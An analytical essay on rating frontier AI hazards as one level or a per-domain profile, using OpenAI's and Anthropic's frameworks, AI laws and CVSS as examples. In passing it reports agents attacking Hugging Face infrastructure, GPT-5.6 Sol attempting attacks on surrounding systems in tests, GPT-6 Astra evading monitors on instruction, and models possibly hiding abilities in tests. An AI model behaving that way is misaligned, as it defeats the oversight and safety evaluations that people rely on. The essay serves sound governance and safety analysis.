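"Cannot rule out" is particularly easy to misread. Developers end up with this result partly because many tests work in only one direction. A model that fails an easy but necessary task is probably below the threshold, but one that passes has shown only that it might be above it. One solution is to enter a range:

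| Evidence | Lowest level supported | Highest level still possible | Level used for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails tasks it would need to manage | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| The model passes those tasks, but direct evidence is missing | Below High | High | High |
| Direct evidence shows the ability | High | High | High |

The developer can choose safeguards based on the top of the range, and a researcher comparing domains can see the whole range. Astra's cyber entry would have been "High to Critical" in August and "Critical" in September. Entering only "Critical" in August would have overstated what OpenAI knew, and only "High" might have delayed precautions.

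Uncertainty also adds up across domains. Suppose a developer rates a model below the threshold in all four domains, and each rating has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one rating is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If the ratings can only be wrong together, for example because the model was hiding its abilities in every test, the chance is 10%, but the mistake would be far worse. Readers can't tell which case applies from four separate confidence figures.

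### Joint thresholds and scenarios

Defenders of profiles can reply that a developer can address these gaps without returning to a single level. It can add joint thresholds for dangerous combinations, or work through scenarios that follow a whole route to harm.

Joint thresholds are quick to apply, and outsiders can check whether a developer kept to them. But the number of possible thresholds grows quickly as domains are added. Four domains have 11 combinations of two or more, and seven have 120. Most of these combinations probably don't need a rule, but someone has to decide which do and at what levels.

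Errors in the ratings also carry over into a rule that combines them. If tests identify a model's true cyber level 80% of the time and its true autonomy level 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, a joint threshold catches only 64% of the models it should. It also misses models if the threshold in either domain is set too high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, expressed particular concern about the cyber thresholds. If OpenAI set those too high, the misalignment safeguards that depend on them would also come too late.

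Scenario analysis can include factors that have no rating. CSIS recommends that evaluators specify the harmful outcome, who is trying to cause it, what they already have, which obstacle the model removes, and which human steps and physical obstacles remain. A scenario for OpenAI's July tests might have described many persistent agents with impossible tasks on shared infrastructure. It would have covered coordination among the agents, which a joint threshold on cyber and autonomy leaves out.

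But someone would have had to think of that scenario beforehand, which is much harder than describing it now. Scenarios also take a lot of expert time, and two teams may choose different ones, which makes models hard to compare. Studying large groups of agents can be expensive too. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate roughly one week of the July incident.

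Joint thresholds therefore suit combinations that developers already understand, such as cyber and autonomy, while scenarios suit newer ones, such as coordinated agents or a chatbot that operates biological design tools. If several scenarios depend on the same two abilities, the developer can set a joint threshold for those abilities and apply it to every later model without repeating the whole analysis.

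## Which decisions need one level, and which need the profile?

A hazard profile is most useful when a developer can act on one domain without acting on the others. For example, a developer can block requests about nerve agents and still answer requests about network security. But a developer can't protect the model's weights separately for each domain, because anyone who steals them gets every ability the model has.

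A single level is enough when the same action is right for every profile that shares it. This is sometimes true for indivisible decisions but usually not for divisible ones.

| Decision | Divisible by domain? | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Which requests to block | Yes | The rating in each domain |
| Whom to exempt from a block | Yes | The rating in the domain where that person works |
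| How strongly to guard the weights | No | The strictest protection that any domain calls for |
| Whether to publish the weights | No | Whether any domain makes publication too dangerous |
| How closely to monitor the model's own actions | No | The cyber and autonomy ratings, and how the model behaves |
| Whether to continue training | Mostly no | Which domains, if any, lack adequate safeguards |

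### One model, two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one Anthropic model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but at launch Anthropic offered the less restricted Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

Anthropic vets people for each domain separately. Its Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards, and at launch the company planned to relax the cyber safeguards soon through a Cyber Verification Program. A vaccine laboratory could get more help with viruses without getting help breaking into networks. Anthropic could have learned from an overall level that the model needed safeguards, but not which ones the laboratory could do without.

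Anthropic also divides access within the cyber domain. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for security flaws but blocks riskier cyber work. All Enterprise customers can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans their code and suggests repairs for a person to review. They can use the less restricted model for this one task without having direct access to it.

A developer can send a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5, released in June, handed certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. It did the same with some requests related to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation isn't a hazard domain, but a developer can attach a safeguard to any kind of request it can recognise.

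Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold for novel weapons, but still restricted some biology research that could serve both medicine and weapons, as it had for Mythos 5. The company had some doubt about the rating, and it could limit the extra caution to biology without restricting users in other fields.

### Releasing a model rated Critical

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber but released it to the public in September 2026 without its most advanced cyber functions. It planned to offer those functions first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else could use the model for work such as writing, programming and mathematics.

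OpenAI also varies access by user. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so two people can send it the same question and get different answers.

Dividing access this way relies on sorting requests correctly, which is hard in cyber because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Fable 5.1's classifiers, the programs that determine what to block, still stop some harmless work. An attacker can also spread a harmful task over several conversations so that each part looks innocent. OpenAI has tried to counter this by improving how its safeguards use context across conversations.

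If a developer's filters were too weak to block some domains while allowing others, the developer would have to release the model for all domains or none, and base that decision on the most hazardous domain. Publishing the weights is always close to this case, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

### Protecting the weights

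Weight protection has to match the strictest requirement in the profile. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5.1, the public version, would also have Mythos 5.1's, so Anthropic would gain nothing by guarding Fable's less carefully.

Suppose that protections run from weak to strong, and that a rating of hᵢ in domain i calls for protection rᵢ(hᵢ). The weights then need

protection = max(r₁(h₁), r₂(h₂), r₃(h₃), r₄(h₄))

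If every domain uses the same table r, and r never falls as the rating rises, this is equal to

protection = r(max(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄))

Under the highest-domain rule, a model's safety level is the highest of its domain levels. The security team needs only that level if a given rating requires the same security in every domain, as OpenAI's standard for High ratings does. Google's security recommendations differ between domains, so anyone applying them has to know which thresholds the model has reached, even though the result is a single security level.

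Risk in one domain can therefore raise the protection for the whole model. When OpenAI concluded on August 7 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cyber, its response included stronger protection and encryption for the weights. The same weights hold Astra's biology and hacking capabilities, so the encryption protects both equally.

### Monitoring what the model does

Cyber ability creates two problems that need different safeguards. A filter on cyber requests can catch a person asking for help with an attack, but no filter on requests would catch a misaligned model that starts an attack while doing an unrelated task.

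For this reason, OpenAI monitors far more than cyber work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run Astra with tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. The monitor may therefore interrupt someone whose work has no obvious connection to security, particularly during a long agent run.

OpenAI has two triggers for monitoring models inside the company. The first is effectively a single level, set at GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI requires monitoring for any model "of Sol capability or higher" during evaluations that involve tools, and during reinforcement learning with tools, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The second trigger is the cyber finding, which extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

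A broad trigger makes sense because the monitor looks for unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour in any kind of task. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so a developer that monitored every model this closely would spend a lot on models too weak to do much harm. Some measure of overall capability is therefore useful for deciding which models to monitor.

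### The pause of August 2026

Training is harder to divide by domain than access is. A developer can leave dangerous biology data out of training, but can't easily improve a model's programming without also improving its hacking.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The main reasons it gave were its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and the preliminary evidence about Astra's cyber ability. It added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent, but it cited no new rating in biology or AI self-improvement. Evidence from one domain and an incident that did not involve Astra were enough to delay training that would have improved the models at many other things.

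Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios said this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

OpenAI had to decide whether each training run should continue or wait. "Critical" would have been enough to justify waiting, but engineers needed to know the domain to work out how to restart safely. They put stronger barriers around model-written code, cut risky work off from the internet and removed shared services that an agent might exploit. These measures would have helped much less if the concern had been biology, and the company might have worked on its biology filters or training data instead.

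OpenAI also varied the pause by type of work. Some Astra training and evaluations already met the new security requirements and could go ahead. The company prioritized moving safety and alignment research to the new environments. It restarted the large run on August 28, but on September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

### The case for one level

The strongest argument for a single level is that most people who need to know how dangerous a model is will never study a table of ratings, and a minister or journalist may have only a minute. The OECD's handbook on composite indicators warns about weights, but it also lists two advantages of composites: they are easier to interpret than many separate indicators, and they help with communicating to the public. Software security experts told CyberScoop that a similar number, the severity score for software flaws, is an imperfect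 but valuable way for defenders to grasp overall severity quickly.

The argument supports having a headline, but a headline can be short and still name its domain. "Critical in cyber" is two words longer than "Critical", and from those words a power company can tell that it should act, while a vaccine laboratory can tell that the warning is mostly about something else.

A single scale used by every developer would also let customers rank models without reading hundreds of pages of system cards, and would make it harder for a company to hide that it had fallen behind on safety. But developers would first have to use the same thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so a level based on it would leave out cyber, while cyber alone would determine Astra's level. Mythos 5.1 could then look safer than Astra only because nobody had rated it in the domain that mattered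 most. Separate ratings would at least show that its cyber rating was missing.

A single level might also make it easier for companies or countries to agree on limits. For example, they could promise in one sentence not to train beyond level 3 without outside approval, which would help if they had to agree quickly. But the negotiators would still have to define level 3 in biology, cyber and every other domain. With the same definitions, they could instead promise to seek approval for any model at level 3 in any listed domain, which would be just as strict and almost as short.

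A limit on computing power would need fewer terms because it depends on one measurable quantity, but computing power doesn't measure hazard.

The remaining argument, about bargaining, draws on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict. He argued in the 1960s that limits in war hold best when they are simple and conspicuous. A ban on all poison gas is clearer than a ban on some gas, which invites disputes about how much, where and in what circumstances. Schelling wasn't writing about AI, but a developer under commercial pressure could similarly exploit a complicated policy, because four ratings, joint thresholds and different safeguards for each give the developer more places to look for an exception.

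This is a serious objection to complicated profiles. Anthropic's 2023 rule was simpler than what replaced it, and the company's current policy leaves more to written argument. But the rule's simplicity did not stop Anthropic from later changing both the level and the promise to pause that went with it. A single level also gives the developer a strong reason to dispute any test result that would push the model over the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down under a framework with separate ratings. This is weak evidence, because it is one case and OpenAI judged its own model, but it shows that a threshold for one domain can also bind a company.

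### How laws mix the two

Legislators have to decide which developers a law covers before they can decide what those developers must do. In Europe and the United States, they have used a single threshold to determine coverage and named separate risks when setting developers' obligations.

The EU AI Act has one class for the most powerful general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk". A model belongs in it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may add a model trained with less computing power.

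The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, is closer to a profile. Under its safety chapter, developers must analyse four risks (CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and look for others. Each developer sets its own risk tiers and decides what is acceptable, so the Code does not produce an official level for the model.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also start from computing power, but set the line ten times higher.

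| Law | Which models or developers it covers | How it treats separate risks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | One class of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The Code of Practice names four risks | Duties for these models have applied since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The definition of catastrophic risk lists weapons assistance, cyberattacks and other serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading control | In force since January 2026 |
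| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, with a test close to California's after amendments in 2026 | Similar to California's | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The California and New York laws both address harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York will give them 72 hours.

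A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

A training run can use enough computing power to exceed the EU's threshold while staying well below California's. The developer can calculate the amount before training begins, which is useful for a law because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But the amount would be the same whether half the training text were about virology or none of it. Computing power can therefore justify examining a model, but it is a poor rating of what the examination would find.

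Laws can also add domains to a developer's hazard profile. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law and the EU Code. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation, but the system card for Mythos 5.1 includes one. In a test of simulated influence campaigns, a version of the model without refusal training scored in the range for Anthropic's Tier 2 manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and did not involve real people. A single legal class would have left out both the score and Anthropic's doubt about it.

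### A score with its ingredients attached

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each software security flaw both a single score from 0 to 10 and the individual ratings behind it. It records those ratings in a line of text called a vector string, so readers can see where the score came from.

Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in widely used encryption software, let attackers read secrets from a server's memory. Carnegie Mellon University's *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) gives its score under version 3 as 7.5. The vector string behind this score has eight entries, and the first four describe how easy the attack is. An attacker can carry it out over a network (AV:N), without special conditions (AC:L), an account (PR:N) or any action by the victim (UI:N). The fifth entry, S:U, means that the damage stays within the system that has the flaw. The last three describe the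 damage as a high loss of confidentiality (C:H) but no loss of integrity (I:N) or availability (A:N), meaning that attackers could read data but could not directly change it or shut the server down.

For flaws of this type, version 3 turns each entry into a number and calculates

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

ease of attack = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

For Heartbleed, C is 0.56, while I and A are 0, so the impact is 3.60. The ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. Their sum is 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

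Suppose another flaw is just as easy to attack, but lets the attacker shut down the server without reading anything. Its string ends in C:N/I:N/A:H. Because the formula weights C, I and A equally, this flaw also scores 7.5. A bank worried about leaked passwords and a hospital that needs its systems running would rank the two flaws differently, and they can do so using the string. Version 3 has 2,592 possible combinations of these entries but only 101 possible scores, an average of about 26 combinations per score.

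Some decisions need only the number. Businesses that process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher, according to the *User Guide* for version 3.1. An inspector can check this without deciding whether a leak is worse than a shutdown.

### When people read only the score

Many CVSS users use only the Base score, the 7.5 in the Heartbleed example, which covers only the flaw's own properties. Other ratings account for whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and how much damage it could do in a particular organisation. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US government's database of software flaws, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", but the database supplies only the Base ratings, so users have to add the others themselves.

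Art Manion of the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, said in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* that people take the CVSS Base score, stop thinking and treat it as a risk assessment. He thought relying on that score alone was potentially dangerous.

The missing ratings can change the result a great deal. In Carnegie Mellon's figures for version 2, Base scores put 47% of the flaws that the center scored in the top band. Adding information about current threats reduced this to 27%, and adding the affected organisations' circumstances reduced it to 8%. A security team that relied on Base scores alone would have treated many of these flaws as more urgent than they were.

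FIRST, which owns CVSS, responded in version 4 by labelling the score with what it includes. CVSS-B is the Base score alone, CVSS-BT adds the threat, CVSS-BE adds the environment, and CVSS-BTE includes all three. FIRST wanted to reinforce the idea that CVSS is more than the Base score, according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). When users leave out the threat and environment, the calculation assumes the most severe values for both (FIRST, *CVSS v4.0 User Guide*, 2023), so a missing rating cannot make a flaw look safer.

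Publishing the component ratings behind a score doesn't make them reliable. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports that 68% of CVSS users who rated the same flaws again in a follow-up survey gave a different severity rating the second time. Among those surveyed, 85% found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. If specialists rate a documented software flaw inconsistently, AI assessors probably won't do better with a frontier model. But published component ratings do let outsiders see which component changed, which they couldn't tell from two different overall scores.

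### Profiles for AI systems and agents

Researchers have proposed several profiles for AI, but most were not designed for severe hazards. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2023) proposed a standard report for regulators and companies that buy AI systems. The report covers nine categories of risk, including privacy, bias, security, and abuse and misuse. A summary table shows whether each risk applies to the system and whether the developer has done anything about it. Sherman and Eisenberg wrote profiles of five products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot.

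A yes-or-no table is easy to read, but it gives a remote risk the same weight as one that is already causing harm. Sherman and Eisenberg acknowledged this problem but chose yes or no as more conservative than scores, which would need subjective weights until enough data on actual harms existed. The categories are also too broad for frontier models. Automated cyberattacks and weapons assistance would both fit under abuse and misuse, so Alder and Birch could have identical entries.

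The proposal is more useful for deciding who should write a profile. Sherman and Eisenberg worked from public information, without the developers' help. An outsider is less likely to leave out something embarrassing, but the developer knows about its own unpublished tests. A blank may therefore mean different things depending on who left it, so a hazard profile should name its author.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) profiles agents by four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their environment), goal complexity, and generality. Higher numbers mean more of the property.

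| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can affect only a game, while Claude can operate a computer. An autonomy rating is therefore a poor guide to danger unless the reader also knows what the agent can affect. Waymo's car rates higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so neither system is ahead on everything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't combine the four ratings into a single level.

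An agent profile can change when a developer gives the same model new tools or puts it to a different use. In this respect it is less stable than a hazard profile, and developers would have to update it more often.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has two features that a hazard profile could borrow. An agent must meet minimum standards however well it performs overall, so strength in one area can't make up for failure in another. The profile also lists the changes that would make it invalid. It grades how rigorous and independent the evidence is too, an idea from the Common Criteria, a long-established scheme for certifying secure products.

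### A sample record for GPT-6 Astra

A record for a frontier model could combine these features with the ranges and joint thresholds described earlier. Here is one for GPT-6 Astra at its release on September 3, 2026, with a headline that names the domain behind it:

**Critical (cyber)**

BC:Hp/CY:C/AU:X/AR:B

The string lists the four domains in order: biological and chemical, cyber, autonomy, and AI research. C means Critical, H means High, and B means below High. A small p marks a precautionary rating, and X means the developer published no rating.

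| Domain | Rating | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High as a precaution; Critical not reached | Below OpenAI's provisional thresholds on all four tests for Critical | Moderate that it is below Critical; low that it is truly High |
| Cyber | Critical | Found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them | High |
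| Autonomy | Not rated | Can carry out long cyberattacks without step-by-step guidance | Low |
| AI research | High not reached | Solved 78% of real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, below the threshold for High | Moderate |

OpenAI assigned the ratings but not the confidence grades, which reflect how closely each test resembles the harm. Cyber has the highest grade because Astra attacked real software. In one test it broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself, so rating its cyber ability took little guesswork. OpenAI's evidence in biology was less direct.

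The rest of the record covers what the four ratings leave out:

- **Joint threshold:** The record treats OpenAI's joint threshold for long-range autonomy as met, because of the cyber rating and the evidence that Astra can attack without guidance.
- **Behaviour:** In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, Astra never tried, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. But Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.
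- **Conditions:** The cyber results are for Astra with advanced access, without the restrictions on the public version.
- **Expiry:** The record lapses after six months, or earlier if OpenAI retrains the model, gives it substantially more powerful tools or finds that AI progress has sped up.

The headline rating alone would be enough for OpenAI's security team to choose protection for the model's weights, because the company's rules tie that protection to the rating. A hospital could also learn from the headline that it should check its network. Someone designing biology filters would need the table to see biology's precautionary rating, which is a reason not to relax the filters just because the headline is about cyber.

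The headline would still be "Critical (cyber)" for both GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Astra is High in AI research. Listing every domain rated High or above would fix this. Sol's headline would then be "Critical: cyber; High: biological and chemical", and Astra's would be "Critical: cyber; High: biological and chemical, AI research".
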